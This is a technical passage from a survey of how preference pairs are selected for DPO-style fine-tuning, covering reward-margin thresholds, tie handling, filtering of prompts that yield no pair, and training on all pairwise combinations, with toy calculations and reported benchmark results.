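Sorting by score labels the higher-scored response as better even when readers would be nearly split. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a label is wrong with probability $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin. This probability is 40% for A and B, which have a margin of 0.4, and 5% for A and H, which have a margin of 3.0. The average across the 27 toy pairs that have a winner is 28%. Keeping only pairs with a margin of at least 1.0 lowers it to 17%.

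Scoring errors are a separate problem because they can cause the response that readers like less on average to be labeled as preferred. In the Bradley-Terry case, the ranking is right but readers' preferences differ. A wide margin protects against both problems.

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) treats the reward as a weighted sum of features and adds a random error to each reward difference. When a model is fitted on the resulting preference pairs, the error pulls its weights toward zero. For example, if the true margin is 1.0 and the error adds or subtracts 2.0 with equal chance, the better response wins 61% of the time instead of 73%. A margin of 0.45 with no error would produce the same win rate.

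Selecting pairs by their observed margin makes the fitted weights too large, because some pairs pass the filter when the error widens their margin. Deng and colleagues argue that this inflation can offset the shrinkage, though nothing guarantees that the two cancel. They add that if the selected pairs are perfectly separable, the weights can grow without limit, so the trainer has to stop early or regularize.

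### RS-DPO: every pair above the threshold

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, use a threshold to get several pairs out of each pool. The fine-tuned model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. For each of the 120 possible pairs, the trainer computes $\sigma\big((r_i-r_j)/\tau\big)$, with the higher score first, and keeps the pair if the result exceeds a threshold $\eta$. DPO then trains on all the pairs that remain. ("RS" stands for rejection sampling, which here only means throwing away pairs below the threshold.)

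When the temperature $\tau$ is 1, the computed quantity is the Bradley-Terry probability that the higher-scored response is preferred. A threshold of 0.85 therefore keeps pairs with a reward margin above 1.73, whose labels should be right more than 85% of the time.

On the toy pool, requiring a margin of at least 1.0 keeps 13 of the 28 pairs, and H is the rejected response in 7 of them. At $\eta = 0.85$, only five pairs remain, and H is the rejected response in all of them. A stricter threshold gives cleaner labels, but H, the outlier, becomes the rejected response in a larger share of the pairs.

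Khaki and colleagues trained a Llama-2-7B model on 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They varied $\eta$ in one experiment and $\tau$ in another. Both affect the results only through the minimum reward margin $\tau\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, so the table uses that margin for both experiments. The win rates come from an older version of AlpacaEval, with 300 questions, a weaker baseline and no length correction. For MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

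| Minimum reward margin | Pairs | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 ($\eta=0.80$, $\tau=1$) | 63,938 | 79.67 | 5.36 |
| 1.39 ($\eta=0.85$, $\tau=0.8$) | 63,796 | 77.33 | 5.31 |
| 1.56 | 45,668 | 76.92 | 5.51 |
| 1.73 | 32,640 | 74.17 | 5.49 |
| 1.91 | 22,951 | 71.00 | 5.40 |
| 2.08 | 16,160 | 71.33 | 5.43 |
| 2.20 | 12,795 | 73.75 | 5.44 |
| None, best versus worst | 10,300 | 72.48 | 5.34 |

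The first two rows describe nearly identical datasets, yet their win rates differ by 2.3 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Even so, the win rate on AlpacaEval tends to rise as the threshold falls, while MT-Bench scores are slightly higher in the middle of the range. On a second set of prompts, from the question-answering dataset WebGPT, the lowest threshold gave the worst result, 67.56% compared with 74.92% at a margin of 1.73. These experiments don't identify a best threshold.

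The lower thresholds also produced up to five times as much training data. To control for this, Khaki and colleagues cut their datasets to an average of one pair per prompt and report that their method still beat the alternatives on MT-Bench. This result supports the method over best-versus-worst selection, but it doesn't show whether one threshold works better than another.

Even the most lenient of these thresholds kept only 5% of the about 1.24 million candidate pairs (120 for each of 10,300 prompts). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about pairs with margins of 0.5 or 1.0, where the label noise is worst.

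### Filtering as a substitute for exact probabilities

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng et al., 2024) arrives at a margin filter from a different theory. It defines a response's reward as its expected win rate against the current policy's own answers, a number between 0 and 1. For a pair of responses, the ideal training label is the probability $p=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. Nobody can measure these win rates exactly, so the practical version uses the ordinary DPO loss, which treats $p$ as 1.

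That shortcut is accurate only if $p$ is close to 1. But two win rates can differ by at most 1, so $p$ cannot exceed 0.73 without rescaling. Multiplying the rewards and the loss's $\beta$-like parameter by the same constant raises $p$ without changing the policy that training aims for. Raising $p$ to 0.95 takes a constant of about 3.3 for a win-rate gap of 0.9 and about 29 for a gap of 0.1. Larger constants make the target harder to learn from limited data, so Rosset and colleagues drop pairs with small gaps.

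In the experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model writes five responses and GPT-4-Turbo writes a sixth. GPT-4-Turbo then scores all six side by side on a six-point scale. The chosen response must score at least 5, and the rejected one must score at least 2 points lower. If the chosen response came from the model in training, a gap of 1 point is enough. Every pair that meets these conditions goes into the training set. A pair scored 3 and 1 has the required gap, but the rule excludes it because neither response is good.

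Rosset and colleagues separately tested a margin filter on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. Training on all 63,000 pairs for one epoch gave a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 9.60%. A shorter run on only the 42,000 pairs whose scores differed by at least 1 point out of 10 gave 11.60%. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the gain could be noise.

### An upper limit as well as a lower one

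RS-DPO and Direct Nash Optimization discard pairs with narrow margins and keep all those with wide ones. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether a margin can be too wide. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored each response individually from 0 to 9. The responses came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model being trained and from other open models. *AIR* used these scores to build three datasets of equal size, with margins of 1, 2–3, and 4 or more.

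The middle group gave the best model. Averaged over six benchmarks, it beat the narrow margins by 1.29 points and the wide ones by 5.42. On Arena-Hard, it led by 0.2 and 11.8 points respectively. He and colleagues attribute the wide group's poor results to overfitting on comparisons that are too easy. Label noise can't explain them, because the widest pairs should have the most reliable labels. The finding partly agrees with the grid of 21 pairings by Xiao and colleagues, in that the extremes did worse than a wide but ordinary gap.

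Part of the loss may come from the prompts. In a separate experiment with five responses per prompt, He and colleagues found that prompts with a score variance of at most 1.5 made better training data than prompts with a higher variance. Five scores that span four points have a variance of at least 1.6, so every pair with a margin of 4 or more in such a pool comes from a higher-variance prompt. The two experiments may therefore partly measure the same thing.

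The absolute scores mattered more than the margin. With the distribution of margins held fixed, pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 outperformed pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points on average, and by 17.1 on Arena-Hard. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters most. When He and colleagues added their rules one at a time to a pipeline with 14,000 pairs, the margin rule raised the average score from 42.15 to 42.60, and requiring high absolute scores then raised it to 43.96.

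He et al. also compared sources of responses. Pairing one response from the model being trained with each of four responses from other models scored 1.38 points higher than using pairs from other models only, and 2.56 points higher than using pairs from the trained model only. The reward margins were the same in each case, but the advantage may still come from higher quality in the chosen responses, since some of the other models were stronger.

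When pairs combine responses from the trained model and another model, each source should supply the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others. The average on three benchmarks fell from 29.39 to 23.37 when the chosen response always came from the trained model and the rejected one always from another model, and to 15.88 when the sources were reversed. He et al. suspect that the model learns to recognize a response's source instead of its quality.

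In the toy dataset, a margin floor of 1.0 and a ceiling of 1.5 leave eight pairs. H appears in only two of them, rejected in favor of F and G. Adding a quality requirement that the chosen response be A or B removes those two, leaving six pairs that match A with D, E, F and G, and B with F and G. The limits are arbitrary, but the example shows that a ceiling limits the outlier's influence in a way that a higher floor can't.

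### Margins from the model's own probabilities

The filters so far use scores from an outside reward model or judge. Deng and colleagues combine the margin between these scores with an implicit margin. To compute the implicit margin, they fine-tune a small language model on a seed set of preference pairs and measure how much the training raised the log-probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one.

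One of their rules simply adds the two margins, so a very wide margin of either kind can carry a pair into the training set. A stricter rule converts each margin into a number between 0 and 1, by clipping it to a range and rescaling, and combines the results $p$ and $q$ as

$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)} .$$

Two values of 0.8 combine to 0.94, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, so a pair needs support from both margins to rank near the top.

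Deng and colleagues tested the rules on existing preference pairs from three datasets: summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH), and UltraFeedback. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs selected from each. The table gives its win rates against reference answers, judged by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
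|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.00 | 70.25 | 61.49 |
| Random 2,000 | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Widest reward margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Reward margins near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Widest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Sum of both margins | 63.75 | 85.25 | 91.55 |
| Strict combination | 83.25 | 87.25 | 90.68 |
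| All pairs | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

On all three datasets, pairs with wide reward margins gave better models than pairs with margins near zero. The combined rules did well on TL;DR and UltraFeedback, but on HH, training on every pair gave a better model than either of them. On TL;DR, training on 2,000 random pairs gave a model ten points better than training on the whole dataset, although a random subset has the same share of wrong labels. Some of the benefit of filtering must therefore come from training for fewer steps.

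These labels came with the datasets, so the reward model could score a rejected response above the chosen one. When the reward model ranks the responses itself, the chosen response never scores lower, and a filter can only remove pairs with narrow margins. Deng and colleagues also tested this case, training in rounds on best-versus-worst pairs from fresh samples and keeping only the quarter with the largest combined margins. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 reached 54.99%, roughly three points above the standard procedure.

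In *RMO* (Reward Margin Optimization), Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) use no outside scores. They define the "reward margin" as the log-probability that a language model gives the chosen response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one, without a reference model. After training a proxy model on the full dataset, they remove pairs whose margin was negative before training and fell further during it, reasoning that the label is probably wrong. They also discard some pairs whose margin under the proxy stays close to zero.

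The printed formula for this last step probably contains a sign error, because it would keep the pairs with small margins and discard those with large ones, contrary to the text. For the smallest Llama model, the standard deviation of the margins within a batch was about 140 and the filter's cutoff was 14, so discarding the pairs below the cutoff would remove a few percent of the data. Ru and colleagues report removing 6%.

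Their full method also spreads wide and narrow margins evenly over the training batches and adds a loss term that encourages wider margins. On four models with one to three billion parameters, the filter alone raised the length-controlled win rate over the starting model by an average of 2.8 points. When the batches already had an even spread of margins, the filter added only 0.9 points. Removing about 10% of the data worked best for the smallest Llama model. Khaki and colleagues discarded at least 95% of their candidate pairs, but they had 120 pairs per prompt. Ru and colleagues had only one human-labelled pair per prompt, so removing a pair also removed its prompt.

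### When a small margin is an advantage

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) appears to contradict all of this, because it found that pairs with the smallest margins were the best to train on. Yang and colleagues started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through one round of DPO. They sampled eight responses per prompt from it, computed the implicit margin for each of the 28 pairs, and picked one pair. PairRM, standing in for a human annotator, then decided which response in that pair was better. Picking the pair with the smallest implicit margin gave a better model than picking at random, and picking the largest gave a worse one, whether PairRM or GPT-4 judged the results. Over three rounds, picking the smallest margin kept improving the model, while random selection stopped helping and then made it worse.

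Both the margin and the decision here differ from those in a reward threshold. Yang and colleagues had no scores yet and were deciding which labels to pay for. A small implicit margin meant that the policy had not learned to tell the two responses apart, though they could still differ widely in quality. If the policy gave A and H the same implicit reward, that pair would go to the annotator first, and it would also pass any reward threshold in this section.

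Agreement between the policy and PairRM was weak. The policy's ranking matched PairRM's on 55% of the pairs with the smallest implicit margins within each prompt, and on 63% of those with the largest. The implicit margin was evidently a poor guide to the size of the reward margin.

The experiment also had no label noise. Yang and colleagues treated PairRM's rankings as the truth, so even two nearly equal responses got a correct label. Human annotators would often disagree about such pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs are harder to annotate than others, but their measure of cost doesn't account for this.

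Deng and colleagues disagree and favour large implicit margins. The disagreement probably depends on how many labels are wrong. When many are, a pair that a separately trained model ranks the same way as the label is more likely to be labelled correctly. When all the labels are right, a matching ranking only means that there is less left to learn from the pair, and DPO gives it little weight. Their own results are mixed, since the widest implicit margins did worse than margins near zero on TL;DR. For a trainer with a pool of scored responses, the evidence is stronger for filtering on the reward margin than on the implicit one.

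### Keeping every pair with a softer label

A threshold treats a pair just above it as certain and a pair just below it as worthless. The alternative is to keep both and tell the loss how certain each label is. Margin matching preference optimization (MMPO) does this. It converts the quality gap into a Bradley-Terry probability $p=\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ and uses that as the target in place of 1. With $\hat m$ for the policy's implicit margin, the loss on a pair is

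$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\,p\log\sigma(\hat m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\hat m).$$

Direct Nash Optimization has a loss of the same form in its theoretical version, with win rates as the rewards.

Each training update widens the implicit margin $\hat m$ in proportion to $p-\sigma(\hat m)$. This term is zero when $\hat m$ equals the reward margin, so training does not keep driving the two responses apart. If the two margins matched for every possible pair, the policy would be the KL-optimal one.

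At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a gradient weight of 0.5. With soft labels, the initial weight is 0.45 for A and H, 0.10 for A and B, and 0.025 for D and E. The noisy pairs stay in the dataset but have little influence, and nobody has to choose a cutoff.

Soft labels need scores on the right scale. If the toy rewards were ten times smaller, the target for A and H would be 57% instead of 95%, and the model would learn very little from the pair. If they were ten times larger, nearly every target would be close to 100% and the loss would behave like ordinary DPO. A trainer can correct the scale by collecting some human comparisons and multiplying the rewards by the constant that makes the predicted probabilities match the votes. A threshold is easier to set, because keeping the third of the pairs with the widest margins doesn't depend on the scale.

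Soft labels also don't address outliers. They give the most influence to the pairs with the widest margins, which in the toy pool are the ones in which H is the rejected response. Results from He and colleagues suggest these may be the wrong pairs to emphasize.

### How a threshold changes the mix of prompts

A fixed threshold affects which prompts are represented in the training data, as well as which pairs are kept. Suppose the model answers three more prompts, and their scores follow the same pattern as the toy pool but are spread twice, half and a quarter as widely. With a minimum margin of 1.0, the widest pool supplies 20 pairs, the original pool 13, the half-width pool 4 and the narrowest none. The four prompts were equally represented before filtering, but more than half of the remaining pairs come from one of them.

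The missing prompts differ systematically from the rest. Deng and colleagues note that ambiguous pairs arise when a prompt allows essentially one answer or is too hard for the model. The responses are all good in the first case and all bad in the second, so their scores are close together. Dropping these prompts may save effort, but it can also unintentionally remove most of a subject, such as simple factual questions. It also conflicts with He and colleagues' finding that prompts with low score variance make the best training data.

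The number of pairs that pass a threshold also depends on the reward model. On the same WebGPT prompts, Khaki and colleagues kept 12,611 pairs at $\eta=0.90$ with a reward model trained on many datasets, and 3,449 with one trained on WebGPT alone. The second model's scores were closer together, so the same threshold excluded more pairs.

The mix can also shift during training. In the experiment by Rosset and colleagues, the average score of the model's answers rose from 3.46 to 4.61 and then 5.25 on the six-point scale over successive versions of the model. The number of new pairs rose from about 61,000 to 103,000 and then fell to 50,000, under the same rule and with nearly the same number of prompts each time. Few answers score low enough to reject once most score 5 or 6.

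To remove the effect of spread, the trainer normalizes each margin by dividing it by the standard deviation of that prompt's scores, then applies the threshold. In the toy pool, a threshold of one standard deviation is a margin of 0.84 and keeps the same 13 pairs as before. Each of the three rescaled pools would now also supply 13 pairs. Xiao and colleagues used positions normalized in this way, such as two standard deviations below the mean.

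Win rate within the pool is also scale-free, and it reduces the effect of outliers. By raw score, D's lead over H is 20 times its lead over E. Of the other seven responses, D beats four, E beats three and H beats none, so by wins D's lead over H is only four times its lead over E. The drawback is that D and E end up a full win apart even though their scores are almost equal. Rosset and colleagues' algorithm estimates win rates from sampled comparisons, and with enough comparisons from a noisy judge, D and E would again be close.

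Normalization brings back the noise that the threshold was meant to remove. In the narrowest of the four pools, one standard deviation is a margin of 0.21, and a label at that margin is wrong 45% of the time. Normalizing corrects a distortion if the spread is small because the reward model uses a compressed scale for that kind of prompt, but it turns near-ties into training pairs if the spread is small because the answers are equally good. A trainer who can't tell which cause applies could require a modest raw margin to keep out the noisiest labels, and limit the number of pairs per prompt so that a few widely spread pools don't dominate the data.

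## Ties and prompts that yield no pair

Even without a threshold, some prompts yield no pair. A judge that scores in whole numbers often gives several responses the same score. A reward model with continuous scores almost never does, but it may separate two equally good responses by a meaningless 0.01. On tasks with a correct answer, such as math problems, each response is either right or wrong, so a prompt yields no pair if the model gets every attempt right or every attempt wrong.

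### Ties from a coarse judge

If a judge rounded the toy scores to whole numbers, with halves going up, A and B would both score 2, C to G would all score 1, and H would score −1. The number of tied pairs would rise from 1 to 11 out of 28.

Best-versus-worst selection still works on this pool because H is alone at the bottom. The trainer can pick either A or B at random as the chosen response, since both are better than H. Random picking does harm when every response in the pool has the same score. The "chosen" and "rejected" labels are then random, yet the pair starts with as much weight as any other. Over many prompts, the effects of these random labels cancel on average, but they add noise to the gradient, and training for several epochs on the same labels teaches the model to fit them.

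*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe that has to deal with such ties. The team trained two Japanese language models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model answers each prompt four times at a temperature of 1.0, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. For one set of safety prompts, it scores safety from 1 to 5 instead. The recipe pairs the best answer with the worst. If several answers share the top score, it picks one of them at random. If several share the bottom score, it takes at most two and pairs each with the same chosen response.

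A helpfulness prompt stays in the dataset only if its best answer scores at least 7 and its worst at least 2 points lower. For safety prompts, the best answer must score at least 4 and the gap must be at least 1. (Another filter limits the difference in length.)

The minimum gap probably removes more prompts than exact ties do. Suppose the judge gave only scores of 7, 8 and 9, each equally often. All four answers would have the same score for just 4% of prompts, but 38% of prompts would lack a 7, a 9 or both, and so would have no two answers far enough apart to form a pair. More than half of prompts would have a tie for first place.

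Allowing two rejected responses also gives more weight to prompts on which good answers are rare. Scores of 9, 7, 7 and 7 give two pairs, while 9, 9, 9 and 7 give only one. Liu and colleagues compare their finished models with other models, which doesn't isolate the effect of this rule.

Another way to break ties is to have the judge score each response several times and average the scores. In one experiment in *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had a 405-billion-parameter Llama model score each response ten times from 0 to 10 and used the average. Suppose a judge gives one response an 8 in 60% of readings and a 7 in the rest, and gives a slightly worse response an 8 in 40% and a 7 in the rest. Single scores would often tie, but over many readings the averages would approach 7.6 and 7.4.

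| Readings per response | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 10 | 76% | 12% | 13% |

Averaging the judge's scores over ten readings turns most of the ties into correctly ordered pairs and slightly lowers the error rate. But it takes ten times as much judging, and it only helps if the scores vary from one reading to the next. It can't remove a bias that all ten readings share.

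### Near-ties, and a loss that allows for them

With a continuous reward model, the trainer has to decide what counts as a tie. Trainers usually drop near-ties such as D and E. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Llama 3, for example, discarded pairs of similar responses. Chen and colleagues argue that this wastes information, since a tie is evidence that two responses are about equally good.

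The Bradley-Terry model has no room for a tie, so they replaced it with two older models that do. The first, published by Rao and Kupper in 1967, assumes that a judge can't perceive differences below some threshold $\alpha$. With $d$ for the reward of response $i$ minus that of response $j$, the probabilities of a win and a tie are

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(i \sim j) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

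The other model, published by Davidson in 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(i \sim j) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(i \succ j).$$

Chen and colleagues assumed that two equally good responses tie half the time, which gives $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$. At $\nu = 1$, Davidson's model is equivalent to two independent Bradley-Terry votes, each at half the reward margin, with a split vote counting as a tie. On the toy pool, D and E tie about 50% of the time under either model. Under Rao and Kupper's model, A and F tie 33% of the time and A and H tie 11%. Under Davidson's, these rates are 44% and 30%.

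In training, $d$ is the policy's implicit margin, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled outcome, either a win or a tie. A tied pair pulls its margin toward zero. Every margin starts at zero, so tied pairs have no effect until updates from other pairs move their margins away from it.

Chen and colleagues tested this on translation into English from Chinese and French, using a seven-billion-parameter model. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so ties made up half of the combined data. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. Those summaries had no scores, so they first trained a model with DPO and, for each prompt,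 treated the pair with the smallest implicit margin as a tie.

Adding ties to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better response as the winner, lowered quality at nearly every level of KL divergence from the reference model. With either of the new losses, training on the same data did not improve the best translations or summaries over DPO on clear pairs alone, but the model reached about the same quality at a smaller KL divergence.

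The effect on new pairs was larger. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO trained only on clear pairs gave tied translations an average implicit margin of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. The margins between translations of nearly equal quality were therefore often large, in both directions. Rao and Kupper's loss reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. Dropping near-ties keeps bad labels out of the data, but it also lets the model learn large margins between responses of similar quality.

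These ties came from automatic scores and a trained model. Chen and colleagues had no substantial dataset in which people had marked ties, and they suggest testing the losses on one. Giving ties a soft label of one half is simpler and might work as well. It pulls the implicit margin toward zero without a new preference model, but the main experiments compare the new losses only with ordinary DPO. Two years later, the LLM-jp-4 recipe still handles ties when selecting pairs and trains with the ordinary loss.

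### When every answer is right or every answer is wrong

A tie-aware loss can train the model to keep the relative probability of two responses unchanged. But the loss depends only on the difference between the responses, so it is the same whether both are good or both are bad. This matters for tasks with a correct answer, because recipes that pair right answers with wrong ones, such as Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, get no training pairs from a prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong.

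Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and the trainer draws $N$ independent samples. All of them are right with probability $p^N$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. The two events exclude each other, so the probability of losing the prompt is

$$P(\text{no pair}) = p^N + (1-p)^N .$$

| Success rate | 4 samples | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
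| 70% | 24.8% | 5.8% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 3.4% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 72.5% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt with a success rate of 10% is lost as often as one with 90%.

Dropping prompts that yield no pair shifts the training data toward prompts of medium difficulty, and which prompts those are changes as the model improves. Suppose three equally large groups of prompts have success rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. With eight samples per prompt, the groups supply 27%, 47% and 27% of the surviving prompts. If training raises the success rates to 50%, 90% and 99%, the same rule changes the shares to 61%, 35% and 5%, so most of the surviving prompts now come from the group that was hardest and very few from the easiest.

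The LLM-jp-4 data fits this account. The models can reason at low, medium or high effort before answering, and Liu and colleagues built pairs at all three settings. For the smaller model, a set of Japanese math problems yielded 2,251 pairs at low effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. The larger model had fewer at every setting. More reasoning probably made all four answers correct more often, although the recipe's length limits may also have removed some of the long, high-effort responses.

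Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In GRPO, a method that compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt, responses with equal rewards give almost no training signal. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the variance of the rewards approximates how much the model can learn from a prompt. For right-or-wrong rewards, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, and it is highest when $p$ is 50%. The method filters out prompts with very high or very low success rates and draws new ones until the batch is full. The paper reports average gains on five math benchmarks of 4.2% for a three-billion-parameter model and 4.5% for a seven-billion-parameter one. The method outperformed plain GRPO with less than half as many updates.

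The most useful prompts may be harder than those of medium difficulty. *ReNCE* (2026) reports a significant benefit from using only prompts on which at least half of the responses are wrong, compared with dropping only prompts whose responses all have the same reward. It also permanently removes any prompt with a success rate above 80%, to save sampling. With only eight responses per prompt, this would be risky, because a prompt with a true success rate of 70% would get at least seven correct responses, and so be removed, about a quarter of the time.

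Old success rates are also a poor guide to current ones. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) describes a method that selects prompts by their training history, then checks them against the current model. Most of the prompts that passed the first stage but failed the second were relatively easy. All of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, and a DPO trainer with a fixed list of prompts may have no replacements for the ones that drop out.

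Drawing more samples can produce a pair for a prompt whose answers so far are all right or all wrong. Sampling until there is at least one of each takes an average of 3 samples at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 90% and about 100 at 99%. At 99%, this uses a lot of compute to correct a mistake the model almost never makes.

Sampling more responses also produces more checker errors. Suppose the model always solves a problem, but the checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, perhaps because of their formatting. A pool of eight would then contain at least one wrongly rejected answer 15% of the time, and a pool of 32 would 48% of the time. Each resulting pair trains the model against a correct answer. On hard problems, a lucky guess with bad reasoning can also become the chosen response. If extra samples are limited, they are better used on prompts with no correct answer yet, since one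 genuine success there gives the model an example of something it rarely manages.

When all the sampled responses to a prompt are correct, a trainer could also rank them by a second score, such as a reward model's rating of clarity. This keeps the prompt in the training data, but the model then learns style from the pair and may get no better at answering correctly.

### Choosing prompts by their responses

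Dropping prompts whose responses have equal rewards is based on the assumption that variation in a pool is useful. Yu and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. They argue that an unclear prompt makes the model guess what the user wants, so its responses vary widely in quality and some are very poor. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), therefore removes prompts with a wide reward gap or a bad rejected response.

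In the main experiment, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered each of 20,000 real user prompts 64 times. ArmoRM scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair. RIP kept a prompt only if its rejected response was above the median for rejected responses in both score and length, and the reward gap between the two answers was below the median gap. This left 4,538 prompts. The table also includes a 70-billion-parameter model, starting from 40,000 prompts with 32 responses each. WildBench is another benchmark built from real user requests.

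| Model and data | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| 8B, rejecting from the bottom quarter | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| 8B, prompts filtered by a judge | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| 8B, RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| 70B, unfiltered | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| 70B, RIP | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

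Yu and colleagues tried several cutoffs and report the best, so luck may explain a little of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain 9.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, or 13.4 points with the larger model. RIP also raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.2% to 34.6% on a dataset with human ratings, where it removed half of the prompts. A large language model that judged the prompts without seeing any responses did worse than RIP on all three benchmarks.

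The second row of the table suggests that bad prompts are only part of the explanation for RIP's improvement. It keeps all 20,000 prompts but takes the rejected response from the bottom quarter of the pool instead of using the worst one. That change alone gives more than half of RIP's improvement on Arena-Hard and WildBench, but none of it on AlpacaEval 2. Some of RIP's benefit on Arena-Hard and WildBench may come from avoiding extremely bad rejected responses, which it does by removing the prompts that produce them.

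The reward gap seems to be the weakest of the three filters at finding bad prompts. GPT-4 rated 32% of the unfiltered prompts as low quality. That share fell to 8% after filtering on the rejected response's score alone, 14% after filtering on its length, and 26% after filtering on the gap. Yu and colleagues also note that wide-gap prompts, many of them about coding and other technical subjects, are not necessarily bad.

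RIP's preference for small gaps seems to contradict the case for a minimum reward margin, and Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues describe the findings on gap size as contradictory in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* Part of the conflict comes from the pool size. With 64 normally distributed scores, the best and worst are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, so even a gap that is small by RIP's standard is rarely a near-tie.

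The meaning of variation in rewards also depends on the task. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) describes a document-reading model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards that measure how closely each output matches a correct transcription. Its filter drops prompts whose rewards barely vary or whose average reward is very high or very low. When there is a correct output, variation mostly reflects how reliably the model can produce it, but in open-ended chat it can also mean that the prompt was unclear.

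RIP might well discard the toy prompt, because H gives it both a low rejected score and a wide gap. That would be right if the prompt was too vague to answer, but if H just broke off halfway, the trainer would do better to discard H and keep the other seven responses.

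## Training on all pairwise combinations

Best-versus-worst selection uses two of the eight toy responses and throws away the other six, although the trainer has already paid to sample and score them. The opposite approach is to train on every pair. Eight responses form 28 pairs, or 27 without the tie between F and G. (RS-DPO starts from the same full set and then drops the pairs with narrow margins.)

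Training on every pair changes how strongly the loss raises or lowers each response's probability, and gives the model many more updates per prompt. Experiments rarely separate these two effects, so it helps to work out the first one mathematically.

### The push on each response

Every pair starts DPO training with the same gradient weight, one half. In a pool of $N$ responses, the one with rank $k$ beats the $N-k$ responses below it and loses to the $k-1$ above it. Each win pushes its likelihood up and each loss pushes it down by the same amount, so the net push is proportional to

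$$(N-k)-(k-1) = N+1-2k .$$

For the toy pool, with the tied pair left out, this gives the last column of the table.

| Response | Best versus worst | Best against each of the others | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +7 | +7 |
| B | 0 | −1 | +5 |
| C | 0 | −1 | +3 |
| D | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| E | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| F | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| G | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| H | −1 | −1 | −7 |

A and H still get the largest pushes when the trainer uses all pairs. The rules differ most in what they do to B, the second-best response. At $\beta=1$, the KL-optimal policy on this pool would raise B's probability from 12.5% to 20%. Training on all pairs pushes in that direction and best-versus-worst selection leaves B alone, while pairing A with each of the others pushes B down as hard as H. (The actual change in B's likelihood also depends on how much B resembles the other responses, because they all share one network.)

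A random subset of the pairs pushes in the same direction as the full set, on average over many prompts, but with more noise. This holds even for a single random pair per prompt. Whether all pairs beat one pair therefore depends a good deal on how the trainer picks the one. (Tournament pairing is another way to thin out the full set.)

### Later in training

The weights are equal only at the first step, and they shrink fastest for the pairs that are easiest to separate. Suppose the policy first learns the toy scores exactly, so that each implicit margin equals the reward margin, and training then continues until the implicit margins triple. The net pushes, now including the factor of one half, change as follows.

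| Response | At the start | Implicit margins equal to reward margins | Implicit margins three times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.50 | +1.64 | +0.42 |
| B | +2.50 | +1.25 | +0.32 |
| C | +1.50 | +0.93 | +0.55 |
| D | +0.50 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| E | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.39 |
| F and G (each) | −2.00 | −1.36 | −0.56 |
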